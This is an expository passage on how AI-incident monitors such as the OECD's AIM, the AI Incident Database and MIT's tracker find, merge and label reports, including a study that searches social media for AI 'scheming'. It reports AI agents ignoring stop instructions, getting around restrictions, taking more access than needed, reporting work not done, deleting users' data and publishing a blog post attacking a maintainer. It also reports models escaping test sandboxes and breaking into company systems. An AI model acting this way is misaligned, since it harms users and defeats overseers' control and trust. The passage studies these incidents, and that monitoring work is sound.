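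The word "robot" causes similar trouble. *Whose Risks Count?* includes a 2018 accident in which a robot at an Amazon warehouse punctured a can of bear repellent and 24 workers went to hospital. Some warehouse robots use AI to recognise objects, while others follow fixed instructions, and the word "robot" alone doesn't show which kind was involved. The opposite error occurs when a reporter describes an AI system's failure as a computer glitch. Even if the article passes the collection step, a model that relies on the reporter's wording will reject it.

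Better models can only partly solve this, because the article may not contain the answer. When the two students in the FAIL study listed the software causes of each failure, their lists overlapped by 58%. For other causes, such as poor management, the overlap was 40%, and GPT-3.5 found 68% of the causes they eventually agreed on. Anandayuvaraj and Tewari suspect that news articles focus on visible effects because reporters can't see the causes.

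## Grouping reports of the same incident

After the detection step, a monitor has many articles about real harms, often several about the same one. To count incidents, it has to group the articles about each one. For example, the AIID has two reports on the bear-repellent accident at an Amazon warehouse. One headline reports that 54 workers received treatment, and the other that 24 went to hospital. One article attributes the accident to an "automated machine" and the other to a robot. An editor can see that both describe the same accident, but software that compares words or numbers might count two incidents.

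### Measuring how similar two texts are

Most systems begin by turning each text into an embedding, its list of numbers. The usual way to compare two embeddings, a and b, is cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

The dot product a · b is found by multiplying the numbers in matching positions of the two lists and adding up the results. The length |a| is the square root of the sum of a's squared numbers. The score is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and about 0 when the texts have nothing in common.

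Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, which rarely have a meaning that a person could name. For illustration, suppose there are only three, standing for vehicles, water and courts:

- "Robotaxi swept into creek" is (2, 2, 0).
- "Driverless car lost in flood" is (2, 1, 0).
- "Judge hears flood insurance dispute" is (0, 1, 3).

For the first two headlines, a · b is 4 + 2 + 0 = 6 and the vector lengths are √8 and √5, so the similarity is 6 ÷ √40, or 0.95. The first and third have a similarity of only 0.22.

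This measure compares topics, but a monitor needs to recognise events. A report of a second robotaxi lost in a flood in another city would score close to 1 against reports of the first. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) examined 250 pairs of news articles that seemed to cover the same event. The articles in each pair came from different outlets at most a day apart, and had similar titles and at least three names in common. Two people labelled the pairs and agreed on 225, of which they judged 40 to be about different events.

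Names and places can help to separate such cases. *Real-time News Story Identification* (2025) found that embeddings grouped articles better, but that an older method that gives extra weight to rare words did well at spotting stories covered by only one article. An article about a new event is likely to name a person or town that no other article mentions. Zhang and colleagues explain that RiskNet uses two embeddings for each report, one of the full text and one of a short list of extracted facts, such as the actors, the AI system, the cause and the result. The list leaves out background that could make unrelated stories look alike.

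### How AIM groups its events

Articles go through two rounds of grouping before they appear in AIM. Event Registry does the first. The paper *Event Registry*, by Leban, Fortuna and colleagues, describes how it can group articles in different languages. AIM does the second round with the event summaries, using cosine similarity to pick the ten nearest entries. OpenAI's o3-mini, a language model released in early 2025, then checks those entries for a match. If it finds none, the software opens a new entry.

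Picking ten candidates first greatly reduces the number of comparisons. AIM had about 19,500 entries at the start of December 2026 and adds around 30 a day, so checking each new entry against every old one would take nearly 600,000 comparisons a day. Checking only the ten nearest takes 300. *NTS-CoT* (2026) describes a system for building timelines from news that uses the same design. It retrieves similar summaries and then asks a language model whether each pair describes the same event.

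The limit of ten can cause errors on subjects with many AIM entries, such as deepfake scams. The right match could be the eleventh nearest, and the language model wouldn't be given it. The OECD doesn't appear to have published any measure of how accurately AIM groups events.

### Why later coverage becomes a second incident

AIM has a four-day window for adding articles to an event, and the OECD expects later articles to become separate events. The second round of grouping should catch these duplicates, because it compares a late event's summary with those of earlier events. The OECD's expectation suggests that this comparison often fails.

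One likely reason is that the summaries differ. The summary of an entry about a death won't mention the lawsuit that follows months later, and the lawsuit's summary may focus on the court, the claims and the money. Whether o3-mini treats the two as one incident depends on its instructions, which the OECD's methodology page doesn't include.

An OECD entry dated 1 December 2026 covers New Mexico's lawsuit alleging that the chatbot Grok generated sexual images of children. AIM uses the date of the lawsuit, although the alleged images must be older. For the AIID, Atherton and McGregor tell editors that a lawsuit, recall, sanction or apology doesn't create a new incident if it is a later stage of the original event. An AIID editor would look for an existing record of the images and attach the news of the lawsuit to it. If there were no record, the editor would create one and try to give it the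 date of the harm.

Late duplicates therefore raise the total and shift recorded harm to a later month or year, which can make a recent period look worse than it was.

A longer window would reduce duplicates but could merge reports of different incidents. Two similar crashes a month apart are usually different crashes, so the time between articles is useful evidence. *Using LLMs to create analytical datasets* (2025), a study of Colombian news, found that text similarity was the best clue that articles covered the same event, followed by location and the number of days between publication dates. A monitor could use time as one clue among several instead of applying a fixed cutoff.

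### A test on the AI Incident Database

The most direct test of matching AI incident reports is in *Automating AI Failure Tracking* by Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025), who wanted to help AIID editors match new reports to existing incidents. Their data, from an October 2024 copy of the database, contained 815 incidents and 3,805 reports after they removed the "issues".

The software turns a report's title and text into a single embedding, then ranks all the incidents by the cosine similarity between that embedding and one made from each incident's title and description. Russo and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 75% of the data, used 12.5% to check them during development, and tested them on the remaining 475 reports. They measured how often the correct incident appeared near the top of the list.

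| Method | Correct incident in top three | In top ten |
|---|---|---|
| BM25, which ranks texts by shared words and gives rare words more weight | 58.4% | 66.6% |
| BM25 with extra search phrases written by a language model | 70.4% | 79.0% |
| Better of two models that read both texts together | 66.6% | 83.7% |
| Best embedding model, titles only | 77.2% | 85.5% |
| Best embedding model, titles and text | 98.2% | 99.0% |

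The best model usually put the correct incident first. Russo and colleagues report that its mean reciprocal rank was 0.963. This is the average score when each report gets 1 point if the correct incident comes first, half a point if it comes second and a third of a point if it comes third. Together with the 98.2% figure, this average implies that the correct incident came first for 94% or 95% of reports.

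Word matching probably did badly because journalists describe the same event in different words. But the comparison slightly favours the embedding models, which had been trained on AIID data, while BM25 doesn't learn from examples. Results for titles were probably weaker because a headline may omit the company, the place or the AI system. Report length made little difference, with a top-three score of 98.9% for reports shorter than the median and 97.3% for the others.

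The results justify giving editors a list of suggestions. An editor could check three in a minute or two and reject them all if none was right.

### What the test leaves out

Every report in the test belonged to an incident already in the list, so the software never had to recognise a new one. In this dataset, 815 of the 3,805 reports (about 21%) must have been the first report of their incident. A ranking always puts some incident first, even when none matches, so if the software had attached each of these reports to the top-ranked incident, it would never have created a new one.

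An automatic monitor therefore must also decide whether the best match is good enough. Mistakes in this decision don't cancel out, because follow-up reports greatly outnumber first reports. Suppose that 100 reports arrive, 21 describing new incidents and 79 describing known ones, and that the software gets 10% of each group wrong. It merges about 2 new incidents into old ones and opens about 8 unnecessary entries, so the monitor records about 27 new incidents instead of 21, an excess of 28%.

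The way Russo and colleagues divided the data may also have made the test easier. They don't mention keeping all the reports of an incident in the same set. If they split the reports at random, most test reports had other reports of the same incident in the training data. For a test report with four such others, the chance that at least one was in the training data would be over 99%. The model could then have learned about that incident during training.

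Another experiment suggests that this doesn't explain most of the result. Russo and colleagues sorted the training reports by date and trained a model on only the earliest 571, which could have included few sisters of later reports. The correct incident was still in the top three for 92.1% of test reports. With all 2,855 training reports, the score was 95.3%, lower than the 98.2% in the main test, which used about the same amount of training data. The researchers describe a steady improvement as the training data grew, but the score fell to 88.3% in the middle of the experiment. A range of 88% to 98% is a more cautious summary than 98.2% alone.

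Another problem is that editors write an incident's description from its reports. If an incident has only one report, the software has to match an article to a summary of the same article, whereas in real use the description exists before the new report arrives. Russo and colleagues suggest testing the system in the editors' workflow, which would avoid both this problem and the lack of new incidents.

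AIM also has about 24 times as many entries as the test had incidents, so each new event has many more close but wrong matches. Good results on other datasets, such as the Purdue software-failure system's near-perfect grouping score, may not carry over to AIM either. *Using LLMs to create analytical datasets* warns that the difficulty of removing duplicates varies so much between datasets that direct comparisons may be meaningless.

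### What duplicates do to a count

Mengesha and colleagues show how large the effect can be. As well as the AIID, they searched AIM's US entries for cases involving chatbots and self-harm. They found eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. Most were reports of physical self-harm, reports of the resulting lawsuits, or composite narratives about how chatbots respond to suicidal users. After removing the composite narratives and duplicates, they had one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025.

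| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching AIM entries | 8 | 77 | 9.6 times as many |
| Individual cases | 1 | 3 | 3 times as many |
| Entries per case | 8 | 26 | 3.2 times as many |

If AIM had always produced eight entries per case, its totals would have been too high but its growth rate would have been right, with 24 entries for the three cases in 2025. The other 53 entries that year came from a rise in entries per case, which reflects more coverage rather than more cases. Counts of one and three cases are too small to show how fast such harm is growing, but they do show that raw entries can't measure it.

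More entries didn't mean better coverage, either. The 12 AIID entries for 2025 included six individual cases, twice as many as AIM's 77.

Chatbot suicides may be an extreme example because the lawsuits last for years and each hearing makes news. A minor robotaxi crash might get one day of coverage and a single entry, so dividing AIM's whole total by 26 would be wrong. Mengesha and colleagues argue that even a database with duplicates probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm, because so much harm goes unreported. That may be true of the total, but a lower bound doesn't show how harm changes over time. They used figures on chatbot use to estimate the change between the two years.

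### Composite narratives

Duplicates are fairly simple to fix by merging the two entries once someone notices them. A composite narrative is harder to handle because it may repeat cases that the monitor has already counted, add some new ones and discuss a general trend.

A series of AI break-ins in the summer of 2026 is a clear example. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an AIM entry dated 21 July, records that OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OECD's *AI Models Escape Sandboxes, Launch Cyberattacks and Breach Security* (2026), dated 10 August, covers models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot, and includes the Hugging Face break-in again. Deleting the August entry could lose the other cases, but merging it with the July entry would turn several companies' incidents into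 one. The best solution would be to record each break-in separately and attach the August article to all of them.

AIM's list from the end of November contains an even broader entry, about criminals using AI to recruit girls for sexual exploitation. It draws on United Nations reports covering 2019 to 2024, but AIM gives it a single date, 30 November 2026, and a single country, Romania. Readers can't tell from the entry how many incidents occurred or when. A monitor could put such articles in a separate category and leave them out of its incident count.

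### Unrelated events in one entry

Software can also combine unrelated events. One OECD entry dated 1 December 2026 joins a test in the UK to real attacks in Canada. In the UK, OpenAI's GPT-6 models broke into a simulated company network. In Canada, attackers reportedly used AI to steal government data and disrupt public services. AIM lists the entry under the United Kingdom and labels it an incident.

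The same day's list has a separate entry for the Canadian breach, which affected 4,600 people and organisations. AIM therefore shows two incidents when it should show one incident and one laboratory test. The labels are wrong as well as the count, so a search for harms in the UK would find an attack that happened in Canada.

OECD's *AI-Driven Cyberattacks and Military Integration Raise Security Concerns in Europe* (2026), a similar entry from May, combines a Google warning about criminals' use of AI with European armies' adoption of AI weapons.

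The published entries don't show which step caused these errors. Event Registry may have grouped the articles, o3-mini may have merged two events, or a single news digest may have covered both subjects. *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants* (2025) found that language models have trouble with digests, and that splitting them into separate events before classification gave the best results, a step that AIM's published method doesn't include.

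One wrong merge can also lead to another. For example, if a lawsuit covers the deaths of two people who used the same chatbot, an article about the lawsuit may match the entry for the first death, and an article about the second death may then match the lawsuit article. Both deaths end up in one entry, although the articles about them have little in common. The Colombian study reduced this risk by looking for groups in which every article matched every other.

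Several articles about an incident can repeat one source, so grouping them correctly doesn't show how well the evidence supports the incident. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, two people agreed that both reports covered the same event in 163 pairs, and 63 of those pairs came from a common source. Embeddings were poor at distinguishing rewritten copies from independent reports.

### When one system harms thousands

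Even a monitor that groups reports perfectly needs a rule for what counts as one incident, especially when a system makes the same mistake many times. If a recruitment tool wrongly rejected 10,000 people, the monitor could record one incident for the tool, one for each employer that used it, or one for each person rejected.

*Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) proposes recording some events as variants of a known incident instead of giving each a full record. A variant must involve the same system as the incident and have similar causes and harms. The paper uses the example of facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints, where editors could not keep up with full records if reporters documented every Palestinian the system misidentified. Each variant would have its own number after the incident's, so AIID:1544.2 could identify a second variant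 of the San Antonio flood.

Variants save work, but they also change what a count of incidents means. If a single system causes 500 nearly identical harms, the incident count rises by one and the other 499 appear only as variants. This might suit someone looking for new kinds of failure, but measuring total harm would require adding the variants back, which is possible only if someone recorded them.

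The AI Incident Database's current guide leaves much to the editors' judgment. Atherton and McGregor let editors create a new incident instead of a variant if combining the events would hide different actors, places or responses. They also let editors count a coordinated campaign as one incident. For example, the database has a single entry, number 1263, for a reported Chinese state-sponsored hacking operation that used AI against about 30 targets. The entry is dated 13 November 2025, when Anthropic published its findings, although the company detected the operation in mid-September.

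Editors can give one event within a campaign its own entry if it has, for instance, a distinct victim or consequence. This deliberate overlap with the campaign entry makes the event easier to find, but anyone who adds up entries will count the event twice unless they check the links between related incidents.

Some entries cover many harms because the sources don't separate them. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* gives the example of a US investigation into Tesla's Autopilot after more than a dozen fatal accidents. The database has one entry for the investigation. Reports of this kind often lack the details an editor would need to create a record for each crash.

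One solution is to publish the number of people harmed alongside the number of incidents. This gives large incidents their proper weight, but the total can then depend almost entirely on rough estimates for one or two very large entries, as with the AIID's totals for chatbots and self-harm.

The rules for counting incidents can also change. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, written in 2024, explains that editors recorded harms to society as incidents even when they couldn't identify individual victims. Under the October 2026 guide, they should file a purely statistical finding as an issue until someone can identify the events behind it. If editors apply the newer rule only to new submissions, the database could show fewer incidents of this kind even if the harm hasn't declined.

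## Labelling the type, cause and severity of harm

A list of incidents needs labels so that people can search it and count, for example, injuries to workers or faults in self-driving cars. One entry in the OECD's *AIM*, dated 5 June 2026, covers a training exercise off the Texas coast in which the propeller of a military drone, Shield AI's V-BAT, partly severed a Romanian naval officer's fingers. The entry lists the harm type as physical injury, the people affected as workers, the country as the United States, the AI system's task as "goal-driven organisation" and the industry as government, security and defence. Other entries also list the business function and the system's degree of autonomy.

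Some of these labels are much easier to get right than others. Any article about a drone accident that injured someone would mention the injury, but it might not explain whether the drone's AI contributed to the accident.

### Taxonomies of harm and of cause

CSET, the Georgetown research centre, made a taxonomy of harm that classifies what happened to the victims of AI incidents. Krawczyk and colleagues explain that under this taxonomy an event must have four elements to count as an AI harm: a person or thing that was harmed, the harm itself, an AI system, and a direct link between the system's behaviour and the harm. The taxonomy also separates tangible harm, which requires observable injury, loss or damage, from intangible harm, such as a violation of privacy.

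The MIT domain taxonomy has seven domains, such as discrimination and malicious use, and 24 subdomains. Sidhu and colleagues class it as a taxonomy of harm. But Mylius (2025) points out in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* that it describes types of risk and has no specific categories for physical injury, financial loss or damage to property. The domain labels alone are not enough to count deaths.

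Some taxonomies classify harms by cause. Pittaras and McGregor developed one for the AIID, called Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF), in *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*. It records what the system was for, how its developers built it and which technical fault led to the harm. The simpler MIT causal taxonomy records whether a human or an AI system caused the harm, whether it was intentional, and whether it happened before or after the system's release.

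The loss of the empty Waymo in San Antonio shows how the labels differ. These are illustrative labels, not the AIID's own:

| Taxonomy | Label for the San Antonio flood |
|---|---|
| CSET | Tangible harm; damage to Waymo's property |
| MIT domain | AI system safety, failures and limitations |
| GMF | Goal: autonomous driving. Failure: drove on after detecting water, for an unknown technical reason |
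| MIT causal | AI system; unintentional; after release |

CSET's taxonomy would group the flood with a warehouse robot that crushed stock, because both damaged property. GMF would put the flood closer to the Zoox robotaxi's wide turn into the opposing lane, although that turn damaged nothing. An insurer would probably want CSET's grouping, and an engineer would probably want GMF's.

Deepfakes show the difference between the two kinds of taxonomy even more clearly. AIM has an entry about a man in Novara, Italy, who used AI tools to turn women's social media photos into explicit images. The harm is easy to label as a violation of privacy and rights. Under the MIT causal taxonomy, a human caused it intentionally. But GMF is used to label technical faults, and the image generator may have done exactly what he asked. A missing safeguard might count as the fault, but that depends on what the person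 labelling the case thinks the developer should have prevented.

### How AIM writes its labels

The model that groups AIM's events, o3-mini, also writes the labels. According to the OECD, the software chooses the three articles it reads by each outlet's standing in its own country, to balance popularity with fair geographical representation. But a less popular outlet, such as a local paper or trade magazine, may have the only detailed account of a fault.

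Like the summaries, the labels date from when an entry is created, so they can miss later findings. The OECD doesn't independently verify the information in the articles, and its methodology page gives no accuracy figures for the labels.

Duplicate entries give a rough idea of how consistent the labels are. A second entry from 5 June covers the same V-BAT accident along with earlier injuries. It has the same harm type and affected group, but it lists the drone's task as reasoning and planning and adds a medium level of autonomy, which the other entry omits. Two more entries cover a researcher's use of Claude to find a flaw in the cryptocurrency Zcash, whose price then fell. Both include economic harm, but one lists the business function as information security and the other as research and development. Two pairs are too few to show how common such differences are, and the model may have read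 different articles for each entry. The OECD could easily make the same comparison for all the duplicates it finds.

In the June entries, AIM's severity field contains only "AI incident" or "AI hazard", so the officer's injury has the same severity as an advert that used a Brazilian presenter's face without permission. AIM also assigns harm types to hazards. An entry about a company that received permission to test self-driving cars in Lombardy is labelled with injury and death, although nobody was hurt. Counting "death" labels without first removing the hazards would therefore include entries in which nobody died.

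Software could catch some errors by sending any incident without a harm type to a person for review, because such an entry is either incomplete or not an incident. For example, AIM labelled a retinal implant that restored part of a blind patient's sight as an incident, but the entry has no harm type.

### The MIT tracker

Researchers have used language models to label the AIID's incidents since GPT-4 was released. *Advancing AI Incidents Classification* (Chen, Do and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4's labels with human ones on 17 incidents. GPT-4 sometimes added its own categories despite instructions to use a fixed list. Its labels were closer to the human ones when it was given worked examples.

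The MIT tracker does this on a much larger scale, covering 1,600 incidents according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*. Mylius, who developed the tool, describes two steps. A language model first reads the reports on an incident, summarises them, identifies the harms and chooses the domain, subdomain and causal labels. It then rates the severity of each harm in a second request, which leaves out the articles' commentary because that had contributed to wrong ratings. The model also writes a short reason for each label, so a person can trace a mistake.

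The severity scale in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* runs from 1 for negligible to 5 for catastrophic. It covers ten types of harm, such as physical harm, financial loss and privacy infringement. Mylius doesn't claim that the levels are equivalent across types, so a 4 for privacy needn't be as bad as a 4 for physical harm. Averaging severity across all incidents would therefore be hard to justify.

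Mylius's spot-checks in 2025 suggested that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. Two points is half the distance from negligible to catastrophic. A few ratings were further off, sometimes because the original reports lacked detail or were inconsistent.

### Testing the tracker against two experts

In the June 2026 test by MIT, the two reviewers discussed their differences over the ten incidents and agreed on a final set of labels. The researchers then compared eight models' labels with that consensus. On severity, domain and cause, several models agreed with the consensus at least as closely as the reviewers had agreed with each other before their discussion. The reviewers had agreed only weakly on severity, so this was an easy standard to meet there.

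The comparison also favours the models. It measures how often a model agrees with the consensus, but how often one reviewer agrees with the other, and the consensus is easier to match. Suppose two reviewers agree on six of ten incidents and settle the other four by adopting each reviewer's label for two of them. Each reviewer then matches the consensus on eight incidents. A model that matches it on seven beats the "human baseline" of six but does worse than either reviewer.

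The models did worst on risk levels under the EU's AI Act. Four of the eight had a negative kappa, which means they agreed with the consensus less than random labels would. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to read the models' reasons and suggest clearer instructions. With all five of its suggested changes, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the reviewers' agreement on every taxonomy. But the researchers developed and tested the new instructions on the same ten incidents, so the improvement may not carry over to others. MIT plans to use a separate set of incidents for future checks.

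Opus 4.6 was also the most consistent model, giving the same label 94% of the time when it labelled an incident repeatedly. Haiku 4.5, a cheaper model, did so only 69% of the time, although it was one of the best at labelling severity. If a model's labels for the same incident vary, one good result on ten incidents may be partly luck.

The tracker's website is inconsistent about how well its labels have been validated. On one page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative describes the tracker's agreement with expert consensus as comparable to the agreement between two experts, but the front page still describes a systematic validation study as incomplete. An earlier version of the *AI Incident Tracker* put 35% of incidents in the AI Act's high-risk class, and the website now gives 26%. New incidents could explain some of the change, but so could a different model or different instructions. A monitor that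 changes its classifier has to relabel its old incidents before it can compare one year with another.

### Self-driving cars and chatbots

When Mengesha and colleagues compared Claude 3.5 Haiku with human raters, they also scored the two parts of each verdict separately. An incident was a full match only if it involved both the right subject, such as a self-driving vehicle, and the right harm event, such as an injury. The table gives the average kappa between the model and each person, and between pairs of people:

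| Question | Model and people | People with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Self-driving injuries: full match | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Self-driving injuries: subject | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Self-driving injuries: harm event | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| Chatbots: full match | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| Chatbots: subject | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| Chatbots: harm event | 0.83 | 0.87 |

The model looks better than the people on the full-match scores, but it did much worse on the harm event in driving cases. The scoring may explain part of the difference. Raters could answer each separate question with true, false or indeterminate, and the model's instructions were to prefer "indeterminate" to "false" when in doubt. If a person answered "false" and the model "indeterminate", that counted as a disagreement about the harm event, but both answers ruled out a full match. The full-match score therefore hides some disagreements that would matter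 to anyone using the separate labels.

Only three people rated the driving incidents and four rated the chatbot incidents. One chatbot rater agreed perfectly with the model on full matches, and Mengesha and colleagues suspect that this rater may have had access to the model's labels. Without that rater-model pair, the model's average agreement would fall from 0.81 to about 0.75, still above the human average. They ran one model once and rightly call the exercise a sanity check.

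A model is hard to judge when people often disagree about the labels. If two people label an incident differently, the model can't match both, so its score depends on whose label the researchers treat as correct. The disagreement may also come from an unclear definition, in which case clarifying the definition would help more than changing the model.

Labellers can also agree fully on labels that leave out the cause of a harm. In *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), the author and a second engineer sorted 20 incidents into six classes and agreed on all of them, for a kappa of 1. Two incidents involved false legal advice or citations, which could be classified by mechanism, as a model's invention, or by consequence, as legal liability. Both labellers chose the consequence, so a researcher studying why models invent citations would not find these cases under that cause.

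### When three models vote

A monitor can have several models label each incident and use the majority label. Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, did this for 6,639 incidents. OWASP is a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks. Three models, Qwen 235B, Llama 405B and DeepSeek V3, assigned each incident to one of 20 risks or marked it as outside the list.

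Precision varied widely between labels. About 93% of the incidents labelled as prompt injection, in which an attacker's text overrides a model's instructions, were labelled correctly, compared with 13% of those labelled as weaknesses in embeddings and the databases that store them. The models often confused these weaknesses with poisoned training data.

These results provide little evidence about news reports of AI harm. Only 342 of the incidents, about 5%, came from the AIAAIC Repository, and the rest from databases of software vulnerabilities. Lambros and Wilson measured precision by checking 323 labels by hand, all of them on vulnerabilities. They did not measure precision for the AIAAIC incidents, so their statistical model started from an assumed average of 50%. In a separate check on 46 incidents that other people had selected and labelled, the classification reproduced only 26% of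 the existing labels.

Voting works best when models make different mistakes. If three models each choose correctly between two labels 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time, compared with 80% if they all make the same errors. Voting can also increase errors. If an unclear definition leads each model to the wrong label 60% of the time, and their errors are otherwise independent, the majority is wrong about 65% of the time.

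As with AIM's two filtering models, the models' errors are unlikely to be independent, because the models learn from similar text and receive the same article and definitions. Repeating a request to one model has an even narrower benefit, because it removes some random variation but not mistakes that the model makes every time. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) used this method, classifying each AIID incident three times and keeping the categories that appeared at least twice.

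Some categories also overlap so much that no single label is right. A deepfake video that spreads political lies could count as misinformation, as the use of AI as a weapon, or as the use of video to get around a safety filter. Lambros and Wilson found that human reviewers struggled to separate these cases too. After corrections for measured errors, misinformation ranked second in the incident data but 13th in a survey of security practitioners. Part of that gap may come from which of the three labels the models tended to assign. Allowing several labels per incident would avoid forcing a choice, but the label totals would then add up to more than the number of incidents.

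### Labelling what companies did next

Language models can also label the response to an incident. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) collected 9,705 articles from AIM, the AIID and AIAAIC for *When AI Fails, What Works?* GPT-5-mini extracted the actions that each article described, such as YouTube's removal of more than 50 channels after disturbing videos appeared in its children's app. About 6,900 articles mentioned at least one action. The model then gave each article up to five labels, 23,994 in total.

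The researchers started with MIT's taxonomy of ways to reduce AI risk, which was drawn from published frameworks. They added four categories for responses it didn't cover: restrictions on a system, legal action, financial measures, and "Avoidance & Denial", which is when companies reject responsibility or deny that any harm occurred. Avoidance and denial are useful to record but don't reduce harm, so counting them as "mitigations" can overstate how much was done to reduce it.

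The accuracy of the labels is unclear because Popchanovska and colleagues give no figure for it. They reviewed 300 labelled texts and revised the instructions until they were satisfied, defining accuracy as their own agreement on whether a label fitted. Each category's share changed by only 1% to 3% under different instructions, but a model that repeated the same mistakes could also produce stable shares.

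*What Comes After Harm?* (2025) gives a better indication of how well models do this task. GPT-4 Turbo labelled the steps that organisations and others took to repair harm in 1,060 AIAAIC incidents, and three people labelled a sample of 200. The model was right about the action 87% of the time and about who was involved 79% of the time, while the people's reliability was 93% and 90%. It did worst at identifying who was involved, which matters because a company's apology and a victim's demand for one can use similar words.

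Neither set of labels shows which responses work, because an article may report that a company removed a feature but usually doesn't report whether the harm stopped. Popchanovska and colleagues also counted labels by article, so a response that ten newspapers covered could appear ten times. Their 23,994 labels are useful as examples, but they don't reliably measure how often companies use each type of response.

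### What an article can't show

The most difficult labels depend on facts that no reporter had. Pittaras and McGregor note that outsiders seldom know the exact cause of an AI incident, so experts have to infer it. GMF therefore lets them mark a cause as "known" or "potential", and according to the AI Incident Database, annotators can add outside information about how a system works. Counts of "potential" causes therefore partly reflect experts' guesses, though these may be sensible.

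From the first reports of the San Antonio flood, an expert might reasonably have guessed that the car's sensors missed the water. Details that emerged with the recall showed that the software had detected the water and driven on, so a label written in April could have sent engineers to look for the wrong fault. The cause of the V-BAT accident is even harder to label. Whistleblowers alleged that Shield AI had concealed technical flaws, but a propeller can injure someone whether software or a person is in control. Without an investigation, even a better model or a more careful expert could not tell from the news whether AI caused the injury.

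Reports can also lack the information needed to judge severity. A person in hospital may recover or die after the last article appears. A report of a biased hiring tool may describe one rejected applicant without estimating how many others the tool rejected. A model that must assign a severity score will then rate only the harm that the reporter found.

A monitor should therefore have a "not stated" label and publish how often it uses that label. Otherwise its totals will overcount causes that are easy to see from outside. The tracker classifies about half of its incidents as intentional. Many may well be, but intent is easy to recognise when police arrest someone for making deepfakes, while a fault inside a credit-scoring model may never be explained in public.

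## Finding incidents in social media posts and shared chat transcripts

A programmer whose AI assistant deletes the wrong folder is more likely to post a screenshot online than to contact a newspaper. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) argue in *Scheming in the wild* that news-based monitors tend to miss technical failures like this. Reporters prefer stories that are novel, emotional or about a death, and databases can take days, weeks or months to add the stories that reporters do cover.

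The three researchers wrote the study for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, with funding from the UK's AI Security Institute. Their system searches X, formerly Twitter, for transcripts of conversations with AI systems, which users share as screenshots or as links to the original chat. Software can find a transcript within minutes of its posting, which might matter if officials had to respond to an emergency.

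### What the study means by scheming

Shaffer Shane and colleagues define scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, meaning that a system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend and hides this from the people overseeing it. They also count "scheming-related" behaviour, which may be only misaligned or only covert. An AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with software tools) therefore qualifies if it openly ignores an instruction. In typical cases, agents carried on after the user told them to stop, got around a restriction, took more access than the task needed or reported work they had not done.

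An "incident" in this study requires evidence of such behaviour but not of harm, so many of the cases would not meet the OECD's definition. Most of the harm that did occur was minor or easy to reverse. In the highest-scoring case, an agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used software library. When the library's maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a blog post attacking him.

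### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

The search covered posts that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting either misbehaviour or alarm, and included an image or a link to a shared chat. The list of over 1,000 keywords was deliberately broad and included technical terms such as "reward hacking", everyday words such as "lie" and "problem", and several emojis. Between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026, the search returned 3,391,950 posts.

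A cheap language model then removed posts that clearly had nothing to do with scheming. Its instructions were to keep borderline cases, and it kept 183,420 posts, or 5.4%. Claude Opus 4.6, a much stronger model, read the text and images of each remaining post and gave it a score from 0 to 9. Only 895 posts, about one in 205, scored 5 or more. After the researchers had merged posts about the same event, 698 incidents remained:

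| Score | What the post had to contain | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Clear evidence that makes an ordinary error the less likely explanation, but the evidence is partial, the behaviour minor or the source doubtful | 516 |
| 6 | Strong, credible evidence of behaviour limited in scope or severity | 152 |
| 7 | Strong, verifiable evidence that would concern a sceptical expert | 29 |
| 8 | As for 7, but more severe, more clearly strategic, or both misaligned and covert | 1 |
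| 9 | Unambiguous, verifiable evidence of serious and strategic behaviour | 0 |

The scale combines the quality of the evidence and the seriousness of the behaviour into a single score, so a 5 can mean either a well-documented minor incident or a serious one with a doubtful source.

The count of 698 incidents depends heavily on the scoring threshold the researchers chose. Nearly three-quarters of the incidents have the lowest qualifying score, so raising the threshold by one point would cut the total to 182. Lowering it by one point would add an unknown number of posts that scored 4.

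### Merging posts about the same event

Deduplication had three stages. The first grouped posts whose short summaries shared similar wording, giving more weight to rare words, and reduced 895 posts to 809 groups. The second merged groups that mentioned the same product and the same kind of action, such as Claude deleting data, if the posts fell within 60 days of each other and shared at least a little wording. That left 690 groups.

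In the third stage, the researchers reviewed every group of three or more posts. They merged two groups about the matplotlib case and split two others into separate incidents, bringing the total to 698 incidents. The paper describes this review as manual but lists Claude Opus 4.6 as the software used for it.

The method worked well on the most viral story, reducing 112 posts about an agent that deleted a user's emails to one incident. But it counted five posts about Replit, a coding tool, as five incidents, even though two described the same deletion of a company's database, two described the same loss of a program's code, and one was a round-up of failures by several products. The database deletion also happened before the study period, since the paper cites a Fortune article about it from July 2025. Like AIM, the method can record late coverage as a new incident with the wrong date.

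Such mistakes probably have little effect on the total. The nine most-discussed incidents account for 161 of the 895 posts, which leaves 734 posts for the other 689 incidents, so at least 644 incidents (92%) have only a single post. That limits double counting, but it also means most incidents are supported by only one person's account.

### The test on 52 posts

To choose a scoring model, the researchers had two experts score 52 posts with the same rubric. The experts' weighted kappa was 0.70. The consensus was the average of their two scores, and they discussed any post on which they differed by more than two points. Nine language models then scored every post three times. Opus 4.6 came closest to the consensus, with a weighted kappa of 0.77, and was also the most consistent. Averaging its scores with those of another model brought no improvement.

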